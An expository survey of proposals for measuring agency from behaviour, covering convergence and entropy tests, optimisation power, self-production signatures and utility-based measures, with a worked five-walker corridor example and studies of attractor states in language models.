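# Measuring agency from behaviour by the predictability of future trajectories

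## What a test of agency observes and what it must get right

Agency is the capacity of a system to steer outcomes toward a goal. People in biology, philosophy, economics and artificial intelligence generally agree that a person planning a journey has agency and a stone does not. They agree much less about bacteria, thermostats, governments and language models. Several researchers have therefore tried to measure agency instead of arguing over the word. Some propose that a system is agentic to the extent that it makes the future predictable by steering many starting points to few outcomes. Others measure how far a system's actions can determine what happens later, how well a goal explains its behaviour, or whether it would behave differently if its actions had different consequences.

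MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, who study agents using causal models, give a practical reason to measure agency. A developer could use the measurement to determine whether a machine-learning model is dangerously agentic. The developer needs an operational test for this, not just a definition. Such a test specifies what data to collect and how to turn them into a score or a verdict.

### The basic quantities

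*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives an example that is enough to introduce the vocabulary. A mouse stands on ice in the middle of three squares and moves once, left or right. It lands on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and slips to the other side with probability 0.25. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the left-hand one.

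A state describes the system and its surroundings at one moment, which here means the positions of the mouse and the cheese. A trajectory is the sequence of states over time. A policy is the rule, possibly random, by which a system chooses actions from what it observes. "Always go right" and "flip a coin" are both policies. A utility function gives each outcome a number according to how good it is, such as 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and 0 if it does not. Going right then has an expected utility of 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left has 0.30.

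Entropy measures uncertainty in bits, by the formula H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x). A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a choice among five equally likely boxes has log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits, and a certain outcome has 0 bits. Mutual information, I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), is the average amount by which learning Y reduces uncertainty about X. If the mouse picks its side by a fair coin flip, its final position has an entropy of 1 bit. Because of the ice, knowing which way it tried to go still leaves 0.81 bits of uncertainty about its position, so choice and position share 0.19 bits, compared with 1 bit without the ice.

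### Predicting actions and predicting outcomes

An observer can try to predict a system's actions or the outcomes it brings about, and being able to predict one doesn't guarantee being able to predict the other. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, illustrated this in 2008 with the example of the chess champion Garry Kasparov. A weak player trying to guess Kasparov's next move can only look for a move that seems good to him, and he would make the same guess for a lesser grandmaster. Yet because he believes Kasparov is the better player, he can confidently predict that Kasparov will win.

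In *True Believers* (1981), the philosopher Daniel Dennett describes an Earthling who overhears Mrs Gardner on the telephone. The caller is coming home within the hour, is bringing the boss to dinner and should pick up some wine. The Earthling predicts that a car will arrive with two people and a bottle of wine. A Martian with perfect knowledge of physics makes the same prediction, but only after calculating all the turning and braking along the way. The Earthling has used what Dennett calls the intentional stance, which means predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires.

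Knowing an agent's goal also helps an observer predict its actions. Dennett remarks that in a typical chess position, perhaps half a dozen of the many legal moves have any merit. The more good routes there are to the goal, the harder it is to predict the actions compared with the outcome. If only one route leads to the goal, both are equally easy to predict.

Some existing definitions of an agent concern actions and others concern outcomes. The list that Kenton and colleagues compile includes one of each. Under the definition based on actions (from Orseau and colleagues, 2018), behaviour is agentic if an observer can compress it using a description of the objective. The definition based on outcomes requires that part of the world move predictably toward a few end states. A test that scores outcomes may wrongly attribute the effects of gravity to a system, while one that scores actions may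 attribute a goal to a system whose behaviour fits that goal by accident, like a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe.

### Optimising and agency

A process optimises, in the broad sense, if its state reliably moves up some ordering over time. The process doesn't have to represent the ordering. For a ball in a valley, the ordering is height, with lower counting as better. The observer must fix the ordering in advance, because otherwise they could rank the last state of any trajectory highest and count every process as an optimiser.

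In *The ground of optimization*, Flint (2020) calls a system "optimising" if it moves from a large basin of attraction to a small target set despite disturbances, and he treats goal-directed agents as a narrower class of such systems. Researchers disagree about what else a system needs to be an agent. MacDermott and colleagues list options to choose from, influence on the world and, most importantly, adaptation. In their example, Mr Jones turns on his sprinkler because water makes the grass green, and he would probably leave it off if his grass needed no water. The rock in the pipe doesn't adapt in this way, since it would sit there just the same if the pipe were wider.

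Other researchers require an agent to learn. Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2026), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, sort systems into three classes: those that map inputs directly to outputs, those that add memory but keep a fixed rule, and those whose rule changes with their own past activity. On this view, only systems in the third class can be agents, but being in that class is not sufficient. This requirement seems to exclude a competent planner whose method never changes, which many people would call an agent.

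Whether a system is an agent may have no single answer. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) start from four conditions: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its outputs to its inputs in pursuit of that goal. They argue that an observer can check each condition only after making a choice that the system does not dictate. For example, a fixed policy that gives different actions in different states is adaptive if any change of output counts as adaptation, but not if only a change in the policy itself counts. Kagan and colleagues object that this would make agency a property of the observer's perspective rather than an objective feature of the system.

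Agency can be measured even if it depends on a frame of reference. Speed also depends on one, and people measure it all the time. Dennett similarly says that we are free to choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but that how well it then predicts is a matter of fact. Anyone using a test of agency must therefore state its boundary, its variables and its standard for a goal, and two tests with different frames can give different results for a thermostat without either being wrong.

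### Four kinds of access

At minimum, an observer has a log of what the system did and what happened. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out how much such a log can predict. They imagine a medical AI that chooses between two treatments and has learned their effects correctly. Doctors then want to use it on patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure. They construct two models of the world that the AI might have learned, both of which fit every observation so far. For the new patients, the second treatment has a higher expected utility than the first in one model (0.8 against 0.2) and a lower one in the other (0.4 against 0.8). An observer therefore can't tell from the log which treatment the AI will choose, even though the example assumes the observer knows what utility the AI optimises. In other cases the data do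 rule some choices out.

An observer who can perturb the system learns more than one who only watches it. Flint describes a short program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly improving an estimate. If someone overwrites the estimate while the program is running, it still converges to the same answer. Most programs would crash or print something wrong after a change like this, but an observer could not see that difference in a log of an undisturbed run.

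Sometimes the observer also needs to run other policies in the same environment. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) describes a hypothetical mouse in a grid with a black hole, into which the mouse falls whichever way it goes. If its goal is to reach the hole, it always succeeds. The observer can tell that this success is not evidence of the goal only by seeing that other policies lead to the hole too.

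Finally, a test may observe the system's internals, meaning its wiring, its source code or, in a neural network, its activations. Access to internals and the ability to experiment do not always go together. A researcher may have all of a model's weights but no way to experiment on the environment where it operates, while a biologist can move a bacterium around without being able to read its "program".

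### Cases with a known answer

People test proposed measures of agency on a few familiar systems and check whether the results are sensible. This is weak evidence because agency depends on the frame, but it can expose clear errors, such as ranking a stone above a person.

A test of agency should not credit a falling stone with any. This mistake is easy to make because, as Abel and colleagues note, one can always describe a rock as having the goal of rolling downhill. Dennett considers a lectern that supposedly stays where it is because it wants to remain at the centre of the civilised world. He answers that this description adds no predictive power, since everyone already knew the lectern would stay there.

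A ball in a valley optimises weakly but is not an agent. It rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the slopes, even if it is pushed on the way, but a barrier across the slope will stop it. A capable robot tasked with getting the ball down would lift it over the barrier. A tree is more robust than the ball. It may sprout a new trunk after being cut off at the base, a recovery that Flint thinks no man-made system can match. He still classes the tree as an optimising system and not as a goal-directed agent, and he sees no division in it between a part that optimises and a part that is optimised. If he is right, robustness alone is not enough to identify an agent.

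Researchers disagree about how much agency a thermostat has, if any. MacDermott and colleagues place it below a fish, which they place below a human. Dennett calls it about as degenerate a case as could hold anyone's attention, and points out that the same mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) describes it as merely reacting. Kenton and colleagues conclude that an existing thermostat is not an agent by itself, because it would carry on as before if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. They do count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent, because its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring. It therefore seems acceptable for a test of agency to give a thermostat a low score, but not a high one.

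A look-up table poses a different problem. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block imagines a machine that stores every sensible conversation a person could type in an hour. At each turn it finds a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and prints the next line. The machine converses as well as a person but, Block says, has "the intelligence of a toaster". A published reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues that the fault lies in the machine's linguistic behaviour, not in its inner workings. Block was writing about intelligence, but his argument also applies to agency. If a table matches an agent's response to every possible input, no behavioural experiment can distinguish the two, so anyone who wants to deny that the table is an agent has to examine its inner workings.

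Finally, a capable agent may do nothing because something restrains it or because it sees no reason to act. Block separates a disposition, which is what a system would do given certain inputs, from a capacity, which is what it would do given those inputs and suitable internal conditions, such as working limbs or a motive. A paralysed person keeps the capacity. On this view the idle agent is still an agent, but a test that records only movement cannot distinguish it from a stone. MacDermott and colleagues instead reserve the word "agency" for systems that act, so Mr Jones with a broken sprinkler has no agency in a model that contains only the sprinkler and the grass. Waiting on purpose is itself a choice, and *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* counts it as potentially highly agentic.

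### The corridor

A toy world, small enough to work out by hand, puts several of these difficulties side by side. The corridor is a row of five cells, numbered 0 to 4 from left to right. At each step a walker moves one cell left or right, and if it moves into an end wall it stays where it is. Each run starts in a cell drawn at random, all five being equally likely, and lasts four steps, which is just enough to get from one end to the other. There are five walkers:

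1. The ball. The floor slopes down to the right and the ball rolls that way. It has no moves to choose.
2. The robot. Its program is to go right at every step, whatever happens.
3. The planner. It can see which end of the corridor carries a reward, and it goes there. At present the reward is at the right, in cell 4.
4. The instructed walker. Before each run a fair coin decides whether it receives the instruction "left" or "right", and it walks that way for the whole run.
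5. The random walker. At every step it goes left or right with equal probability.

Most people would call the planner an agent, but not the ball or the random walker. Yet the ball, the robot and the planner all produce the trajectory 1, 2, 3, 4, 4 from cell 1, and they also match from every other starting cell, so an observer cannot distinguish them from a log of their positions. Tilting the floor the other way sends the ball to cell 0, while the robot and the planner still go right because their motors can cope with the slope. Moving the reward to cell 0 makes only the planner turn round. The instructed walker is as predictable as the robot if the observer hears the instruction. Otherwise, the observer would think it equally likely to finish at either end.

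## Convergence from many starting points to few end states

In the corridor, the ball, the robot and the planner all finish in cell 4, wherever they start. Flint's definition of an optimising system, in *The ground of optimization*, is based on this kind of convergence from a large basin of starting points to a small target set. The system includes everything involved, for example the valley as well as the ball. Flint doesn't ask which part is doing the optimising because he thinks the question often has no answer, just as nobody can say whether the planet or the star is doing the orbiting.

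His simplest example is a program that finds the square root of two. It takes an estimate x, calculates the slope of the function (x² − 2)² at that point, moves x downhill by a thousandth of the slope, and repeats until the slope is almost zero. The program recovers if x is overwritten during a run because the new value is just another starting point. Flint takes the basin to be every number the computer can represent, but the basin of the code he prints is smaller. From −1 it converges to minus the square root of two. From 0 it stops at once because the slope there is zero. From 100 each step overshoots further than the last, and the estimate grows without limit. The program still converges from a wide range of positive numbers, but a tester should check where a basin ends rather than rely on the designer's claim.

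Another example is a team building a house in a sealed chamber with food, beds, materials, a blueprint and suitable incentives. If someone takes down a wall at night, the team rebuilds it the next day. This basin has an edge too, since the system no longer tends toward a house if a disturbance kills the builders. A satellite does not qualify, because after a push it follows a new orbit and never returns to the old one. A growing tree qualifies, though its target set contains many states. Cutting off a branch changes the tree's final shape, but the tree still grows to full size.

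Flint grades optimising systems along three dimensions. Robustness is how many kinds of disturbance a system can absorb, and how large. A self-driving car can recover from being moved to another street, but not from having the memory that holds its code scrambled. Duality is how cleanly the system divides into a part that optimises and a part that it acts on. A robot moving a vase divides cleanly, unlike a tree. Retargetability is whether a microscopic change can give the system a different target set. Altering a few memory cells can make the robot put the vase somewhere else, whereas no tiny change will make a ball roll to a different part of the valley. The tree is in between, because changing the shape of its leaves would mean editing the DNA in all its cells at once.

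Flint suggests that retargetability comes close to the idea of an agent. But retargetability is not enough by itself. Touching a light gate near the bottom of a marble run can send every marble to the left-hand tray instead of the right-hand one, yet nobody would call the marble run an agent.

### Turning the definition into a test

Flint gives no formula, but his definition translates fairly directly into an operational test:

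1. Choose the variables that describe the system's state, and draw many starting states from a stated distribution.
2. Run the system from each start for a fixed time, the horizon, and record the end state.
3. Subtract the entropy of the end states from the entropy of the starting states. The more the entropy falls, the stronger the convergence.
4. Repeat the runs, but disturb the system partway through and then let it run for the full horizon again. Check whether it still ends in the same few states.
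5. Try larger disturbances, and other kinds, until the system stops converging.

The score depends heavily on the choice of variables. A program that overwrites a random 64-bit number with zero lowers the entropy by 64 bits, and a longer number would raise its score further. A walker in the corridor can lower the entropy by at most 2.32 bits. The tester can't avoid the choice by recording everything, because in classical physics two different complete states of a sealed system never evolve into the same state, so the entropy of the full state cannot fall. When a ball settles at the bottom of a valley, the information about where it started remains in the motion of the surrounding molecules. Convergence therefore appears only if the tester ignores most of the physical system, although Flint insists on describing all of it.

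The tester must also say how small the target set is, which depends on how finely they divide up the states. For a ball in a valley one metre wide, the entropy falls by 6.6 bits if they record its position to the nearest centimetre and by 10 bits if they use millimetres. In *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent*, Cool, Hartl and colleagues (2026) based the scale on the system's normal variation. They studied Lenia, a computer simulation in which patterns of active cells hold together and glide across a grid. For each of four patterns, they collected 5,400 snapshots of its undisturbed motion and measured how far these strayed from a typical snapshot. They then blocked small patches of the pattern from view and counted it as recovered if it came back within that range. Three of the four often recovered their shape but set off in a new direction, so a tester would find much less convergence if they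 recorded heading as well as shape.

Whether a system counts as converging can depend on the time horizon. A satellite in low orbit slowly loses height to air resistance, so it converges only over a period long enough for it to reach the ground. Flint admits that if his sealed chamber were left alone for long enough, the power would run out and the house would crumble into dust. He suggests either assuming an outside source of power or claiming convergence only up to some time T.

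Finally, the tester chooses the distribution of starts and disturbances. *Computing Resilience Measures in Dynamical Systems* (2025) defines a system's "basin stability" as the volume of its basin weighted by how probable each disturbance is, so the same system can be stable in a calm environment and unstable in a rough one. The paper also warns that in many smooth systems the time to converge grows without limit near the edge of the basin, which makes the median time a better guide than the maximum for choosing the horizon.

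In *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL*, Dash (2026) ran the undisturbed part of such a test on small neural networks trained by trial and error to walk to whichever cell of a grid the experimenter set as the goal. Dash started each network from every cell and followed it to the end. Neither the grid nor the trained network involves chance, so each run has to end in a single cell or a loop. At least three-quarters of the cells led to the goal in only 17.4% of the 7,760 combinations of network and goal. In 54.1%, at least half the cells led to a single other cell or loop.

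An entropy score would barely differ between networks that converge on the goal and networks that converge on something else. Dash calculated an index of fragmentation, which is 0 if every start leads to the same end state and approaches 1 as the starts scatter among many. It averaged 0.10 for networks where the goal was the dominant end state and 0.20 for networks where another end state was, so the second group converged almost as strongly as the first. But the first group reached the goal from 94% of starts, and the second from 7%. A network that converges on the wrong cell may have learned the wrong goal or may just be stuck pushing against a wall, and entropy falls by the same amount in both cases.

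### The corridor's scores

The starting cells have an entropy of 2.32 bits. After four steps the scores are:

| Walker | Where it ends | End-state entropy (bits) | Fall (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | Cell 4 | 0 | 2.32 |
| Robot | Cell 4 | 0 | 2.32 |
| Planner | Cell 4 | 0 | 2.32 |
| Instructed walker | Cell 0 or 4, equally likely | 1 | 1.32 |
| Random walker | Any cell, all equally likely | 2.32 | 0 |

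The random walker's score seems right, but the ball scores the same as the planner. The instructed walker can do everything the robot does and also follow instructions, yet it scores lower because the tester left the instruction out of the state. With the instruction included, there are ten equally likely starting states (3.32 bits) and two end states (1 bit), so the entropy falls by 2.32 bits and the instructed walker's score equals the robot's.

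The ball, the robot and the planner remain tied at the top when the tester disturbs the walkers' positions. If the tester puts each walker back in cell 0 after two steps, all three still reach cell 4, as long as the run continues to step six. Tilting the floor breaks the tie because only the ball changes direction, and Flint would call the robot and the planner more robust. But the floor was not among the state variables, so the tester had to think of disturbing it.

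### Language models that converge without a goal

Language models also settle into a few kinds of behaviour without being told where to end up. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had copies of the same model debate each other for 20 turns on each of 20 controversial topics. They converted every reply into 384 numbers representing its content and style, then subtracted the average for the topic. The debates started out close together, but by the end each model had moved to its own region. For each of the eight models compared, the average squared distance to the nearest other model's final replies was 1.5 to 4 times the spread of its own. When they repeated some of the debates with new random seeds, the models ended up in similar regions again.

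However, subtracting the topic average removes much of the difference between the starting points in advance, so the convergence is more in style than in content. Changing a model's partner also disrupts the convergence. When Ko and Geiping paired two different models, each tended to shift toward the other's region, though GPT-4.1 nano shifted much more easily than Claude Haiku.

In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked models from 2024 to paraphrase a sentence, then to paraphrase the result, and so on for 15 rounds. The wording soon began to alternate between two versions. On a scale where 1 means that each text exactly repeats the one from two rounds earlier, GPT-4o scored 0.81 and Llama3-70B scored 0.60. The cycle persisted when the researchers switched at random between four prompts, and when they alternated between four models. However,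 each starting sentence has its own pair of end states. Runs from a thousand different sentences would therefore end in about a thousand basins, and entropy would fall little, even though each run resists disturbance well.

Both results probably occur because a model is slightly biased toward some phrasings or moods, and the bias grows each time the model processes its own output. This process is more like a ball rolling downhill than a planner choosing a route. Convergence alone is therefore weak evidence that a language model has a goal.

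### Attractors, learning and the choice of target

In the mathematics of dynamical systems, a set of states that a system approaches from a range of starting points is called an attractor. Flint acknowledges that his concept is very close to this. In a review that accompanies *The ground of optimization*, Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, writes that the definition is not especially new. She also considers the clause about disturbances redundant, because a system still in its basin after a disturbance will converge anyway. She is right if the state includes everything, as Flint intends. But in a practical test the state includes only a few variables, and a disturbance to something else, like the slope of the floor, can change where the basin lies. Step 4 of the test may therefore add little to step 2, but step 5 adds a great deal.

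Dovetail, a research group that studies the foundations of agency, accepts in *Defining optimization* that attractors are optimisers and says that agents are the more interesting class. Flint similarly agreed that a black hole swallowing the galaxy around it would be an optimising system, and that his definition is therefore not yet a good definition of agency.

Kosoy argues that learning is missing. An agent can steer a whole class of possible worlds toward an outcome without knowing in advance which of them it is in. Without this condition, she argues, anyone worried about "optimisation risks" from AI would have to include pandemics and runaway global warming, which need very different solutions. Her condition is easy to add to the test by drawing both the world and the starting state at random. Suppose a coin flip before each run decides which end of the corridor has the reward. Because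 the planner responds to where the reward is, it now finishes at each end half the time. Its end-state entropy rises to 1 bit, which lowers its score, while the robot's and the ball's entropy stays at 0.

The tester can fix this by recording each walker's distance from the reward instead of its position. The planner then always ends at distance 0, and the robot ends at distance 0 or 4 with equal probability, so the planner scores 1 bit better than the robot. But the entropy score seemed attractive because it required no guess about goals, and in this example it ranks the two correctly only if the tester has already guessed that the reward matters to the planner.

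This is a version of the broader objection that the observer decides what counts as a target. In its extreme form, someone picks the target after seeing the outcome. Dovetail's *Defining optimization* does not treat this as a serious threat, and the test rules it out because a single trajectory cannot show convergence. The test also excludes the bottle cap that keeps water in a bottle, a case Daniel Filan raised against other definitions. Flint answers that the water starts in the bottle and stays there, so the target set is no smaller than the basin. The result does not depend on his choice of basin, because if the tester starts the water molecules at random places inside and outside the bottle, an ordinary cap still will not gather them in.

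The tester must still choose the variables, and no experiment can settle that choice. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness is not an objective measure and indicates only how well a formal model fits a system. This seems too strong for convergence, since the fall in entropy, like speed, has a definite value once the frame is fixed. But a comparison between two systems means little unless the tester used the same frame for both, and it is hard to see what frame would suit both a tree and a language model.

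The test can also miss competent optimisers. A program might find the lowest point of a function by algebra, solving for where the slope is zero, without gradually improving an estimate. If someone alters a number halfway through the calculation, the answer comes out wrong. Similarly, a person who counts the paces to a door and then walks there blindfolded can reach it from anywhere in the room, unless someone turns them round on the way. Such systems do all their optimising before they act. A high robustness score shows that a system keeps correcting itself, but a system with a low score may still have a goal.

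### Separating self-maintenance from relaxation

The ball is the most persistent false positive, but there are many others. A metal bar, for example, settles to an even temperature from any starting pattern of heat. The universe as a whole also drifts toward equilibrium, but Flint excludes it because almost all possible arrangements of its particles are already close to equilibrium, which makes the target set nearly as large as the basin. The same reasoning would exclude the bar if the tester counted arrangements of atoms, but not if they recorded the temperature at ten points along it.

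Cool and colleagues discuss a 2023 account of goal-directedness by the systems theorist Francis Heylighen, which also starts from attractors but counts only systems far from equilibrium, roughly those that need a continuing supply of energy to keep going. This condition excludes the ball, but Cool and colleagues object that it would also exclude their Lenia patterns, which keep their shape under disturbance but exist in a simulation without any energy. They suggest that the shape of a system's basins might be enough to place it on a scale of goal-directedness. Heylighen's condition also seems too broad, because a candle flame meets it.

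In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) try to exclude both the ball and the flame. They consider a return to an attractor "too permissive" as a sufficient condition for agency, and list "mere relaxation to equilibrium" among the ways a system can fail to be goal-directed. In their theory, a goal-directed system steers toward states that keep it viable (able to go on existing) and produces the structures that make this possible. A cell does this by building and repairing its own membrane, whereas a flame does not build its candle. Agency also requires the system to adjust how it interacts with its surroundings in light of possible futures, using internal machinery that it maintains itself.

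To test for self-production, an experimenter first specifies the phenomenon and the system's boundary, then identifies the slow-changing structures that channel the system's faster processes and graphs which processes produce or repair which structures. The experimenter then damages the structures one at a time, with controls for general harm, and watches whether the system restores them without outside help. Finally, the experimenter repeats everything with other boundaries and timescales. This is a perturbation test like Flint's, but it detects whether the system rebuilds its own parts rather than whether it returns to the same end states.

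López-Díaz and Gershenson add six "operational signatures". The first, the Semantic Closure Index, concerns what they call interpreters, the structures that turn a signal into an effect, such as a receptor in a cell:

SCI = Σ W(i) · χ_internal(i) · χ_functional(i) / Σ W(i)

Here W(i) is the importance of interpreter i to the system's viability. The term χ_internal(i) is 1 if the system itself maintains the interpreter, and χ_functional(i) is 1 if disturbing the interpreter breaks the link between sensing and acting. Each is 0 otherwise. A thermostat scores 0 because a factory made its sensor and switch and the thermostat cannot repair them.

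The second signature averages the information that present sensing carries about later action and the information that present action carries about later sensing. Engineered controllers may also score highly on it, according to the paper, so a high score means little without the first signature. The third measures anticipation with two numbers: how much the system's internal variables improve a prediction of its future viability, and how much its viability-preserving behaviour suffers when an experimenter disrupts those variables. If only the first number is high, the variables may merely correlate with the future, and if only the second is high, the system may be using ordinary feedback. The other three signatures measure how often the system acquires new ways of sensing and acting, whether it keeps producing novelty beyond any fixed repertoire, and how efficiently it gains skills while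 staying viable.

López-Díaz and Gershenson also describe results that would count against their proposal. The measures would be too permissive if they scored the growing, multiplying polymer vesicles that chemists have made as strong agents, and too weak if they scored living collectives that reorganise themselves no higher than fixed regulators. So far they offer expected profiles, not measurements, and they call the programme preliminary. None of the six formulas directly scores the difference between seeking viability and relaxing to equilibrium. That distinction matters most here, and it rests mainly on the test of self-production.

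That test would give the right answer for the ball, but also the same answer for the planner, whose eyes and motors were made in a workshop. López-Díaz and Gershenson reach a similar conclusion about current AI, which they think may be highly skilled but does not produce its own interpreters or have any viability of its own to protect. This may be a reasonable account of what makes organisms special, but it is much less useful to a developer who wants to know whether a model is dangerously agentic, because a system can steer the world toward an outcome without being able to repair itself.

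## How unlikely the outcome was without the system

Convergence tests compare where a system ends up with where it started. An observer can instead compare what happened with what would have happened without the system. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, turned this second comparison into a number. The observer supplies a ranking of the possible outcomes and a default distribution, meaning the probability of each outcome if the system were absent or did nothing in particular. If the system reaches outcome x, its optimisation power is

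OP(x) = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as x),

where P is the probability under the default distribution. Reaching the second best of eight equally likely outcomes scores −log₂(2/8) = 2 bits. Each extra bit halves the chance of doing as well by default, so a one-in-a-million result scores about 20 bits.

Suppose a robot tidies a room that would otherwise have had a 1/2048 chance of being tidy. The robot scores 11 bits. If there had been an even chance of someone else tidying the room, it would score only 1 bit. The score depends on how likely a tidy room would be without the robot, so it stays the same however certain the owner is that the robot will succeed.

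This suggests a controlled experiment in which the tester makes the same mess many times, leaves the robot out of some runs, and counts how often the room ends up tidy anyway. But a 1/2048 event turns up only about once in 2,048 runs, and a 40-bit event about once in a trillion, so for a strong optimiser the tester has to calculate the default probability from a model of the environment. Yudkowsky accepts that nobody can work out exact figures for most real problems, and he offers the measure as a gold standard.

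The ranking also explains how optimisation is possible when the entropy of the full physical state cannot fall. In Yudkowsky's example, someone forces a switch into the position that saves the world and has to release one bit of entropy elsewhere, perhaps as a photon of waste heat. The outcome still ranks higher because nobody cares about the photon, whereas optimisation would be impossible if people cared equally about every photon.

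### The corridor's scores

If cells further right are better and all five cells are equally likely by default, finishing in cell 4 scores log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits. Cells 3, 2, 1 and 0 score 1.32, 0.74, 0.32 and 0 bits. The second column of results below instead ranks cells nearer the reward higher, and a coin flip before each run decides which end has the reward.

| Walker | Further right is better (average bits) | Nearer the reward is better (average bits) |
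|---|---|---|
| Ball | 2.32 | 1.16 |
| Robot | 2.32 | 1.16 |
| Planner | 2.32 | 2.32 |
| Instructed walker | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| Random walker | 0.94 | 0.94 |

The random walker scores 0.94 bits on average by luck, because some of its runs end well and no run can score less than zero. With a continuous range of outcomes, the average score from luck is 1.44 bits, whatever the default distribution. A tester should therefore subtract the average score for chance, and should not treat a single run that scores 2 or 3 bits as strong evidence of agency.

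The ball again ties with the planner in the first column because, under the uniform default, the slope's effect counts as the ball's own. If the default is instead where an unpowered object would finish on this floor, which is always cell 4, the ball scores 0. Unfortunately, the planner also scores 0, because an agent has no optimisation power under this measure if its goal would have been reached anyway, however capable it is.

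### Improbability and difficulty

A bottle cap fails the convergence test but can score well on this measure. If an open bottle in a moving bag has a one-in-a-thousand chance of staying full, a cap that keeps the water in has about 10 bits of optimisation power.

The measure can also score a task that looks easy above one that looks hard. One early critic compared two ways of writing a string of ten million bits. In the first task, all the bits must be the same. Only two strings qualify, so success scores 9,999,999 bits. In the second, the string must be a music file that sounds nice. Far more strings qualify, so success scores less, even though the task is much harder than the first, which takes only a few lines of code. Yudkowsky replied that the first task seems easy only because people see the pattern at once, and that someone submitting random strings to a checker without knowing its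 rule would find the first task harder than the second. This is a fair defence of the definition, but it means that a high score doesn't show how clever a system is.

A low score also doesn't show that a system did little. Suppose an AI's only goal is to stop a certain coin from landing heads. It can score at most about 1 bit, even if it vaporises the coin and then builds a vast observatory to check that the coin is gone.

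Yudkowsky argues that a high-scoring outcome is strong evidence that an optimiser was at work, because the outcome would be so surprising otherwise. A reader commenting on *Measuring Optimization Power* points out that the strength of this evidence also depends on how likely the outcome would be if there were an optimiser. If any optimiser in the situation would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit outcome is evidence against one, even though the chance of doing that well by default was only 1/1024. An observer who uses optimisation power to test whether an agent is present therefore also needs some idea of what an agent would have achieved.

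### Using utilities as well as rankings

A ranking doesn't show how much better one outcome is than another. Getting the second-best of three equally likely outcomes scores 0.58 bits, whether that outcome is nearly as good as the best or barely better than the worst. Utilities contain this information, but they have no natural zero or unit. Adding a constant to all of an agent's utilities, or multiplying them all by a positive number, doesn't change its choices, so it shouldn't change a good measure either.

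In 2012 Alex Altair, who works on the theory of optimisation and agency, tentatively suggested a measure based on the proportional change in expected utility. Raising expected utility from 1 to 2 would score 1. But if every utility were 9 points higher, the same improvement would be a rise from 10 to 11 and score only 0.1.

Measuring every utility from the worst outcome, w, avoids this problem. The score is then

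OP(x) = −log₂ [ Σ over y at least as good as x of p(y)(u(y) − u(w)) / Σ over all y of p(y)(u(y) − u(w)) ].

The fraction is the share of default expected utility, measured above the minimum, that comes from outcomes at least as good as x. Shifting or rescaling the utilities no longer changes the score, but adding an irrelevant outcome can. If a tidy room has a utility of 1 and an untidy one 0, all the default expected utility comes from the tidy room, so the fraction is 1 and the robot scores 0 bits. If the possible outcomes also include a fire with a utility of −1000 and no chance of happening, both kinds of room are far better than the worst outcome. The fraction then falls to about 1/2046, and the robot scores 11 bits. The researchers who tried this formula rejected it because of such outcomes, although they expected an impossible disaster to lower the score. It instead raises the score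 toward Yudkowsky's original value, and the utilities stop mattering.

Wentworth (2021), in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, took a different route. An efficient code gives short descriptions to probable states and long ones to improbable states, using −log₂ q(x) bits for a state with probability q(x). Wentworth showed that any utility function over a finite set of states can be turned into such a code. One version is

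q(x) = 2^u(x) / Σ 2^u(y).

The length of x's description in bits is then −u(x) plus a constant, so raising expected utility by one point shortens the average description by one bit. For example, a builder who turns a pile of timber into a house makes the world easier to describe in a code that gives houses short descriptions.

The average length is also the sum of the outcome's entropy and the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the actual distribution of outcomes is from q. To see why both matter, suppose a walker's utility is its cell number. Describing a walker that always finishes in cell 4 takes 0.95 bits on average, compared with 2.95 for the random walker and 4.95 for one that always finishes in cell 0. The walker in cell 0 is perfectly predictable, but it does worse than chance because it always finishes in the cell with the lowest utility. The entropy score in the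 previous section includes only the first term.

However, these bits are not a useful measure of optimisation power, because they depend on the scale of the utility function. If a tidy room is worth 3 points more than an untidy one, tidying it saves 3 bits. Multiplying the utilities by ten would not change any decision, but tidying the room would then save 30 bits. Wentworth notes that this scale is arbitrary, since each utility function corresponds to a whole family of codes.

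### Six requirements that lead back to expected utility

In 2023, researchers who hoped to do for optimisation what Claude Shannon had done for information wrote down what a measure based on utilities should satisfy. The measure takes a utility function, a default distribution and the distribution that results from an action, and it should meet six formal requirements:

1. Small changes in the probabilities or utilities cause only small changes in the score.
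2. Multiplying all utilities by a positive constant leaves the score unchanged.
3. Adding a constant to all utilities also leaves it unchanged.
4. The score is zero if expected utility is the same as under the default.
5. An action with higher expected utility always scores higher.
6. The score is linear in the probabilities, so an even mixture of two actions scores the average of their two scores.

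They added an informal seventh, that the measure should be interesting and not weird. In particular, it should not just repeat expected utility.

The first six requirements turn out to force exactly that. By linearity, an action's score must be the average of some score f(x) that belongs to each outcome. By the fifth requirement, f ranks all actions in the same order of expected value as the utility function u does. A theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern says that two functions can agree in this way only if one is a shifted and rescaled copy of the other, so f = ku + c for some positive k. The fourth requirement then fixes c, which leaves

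score = k × (expected utility after the action − expected utility by default).

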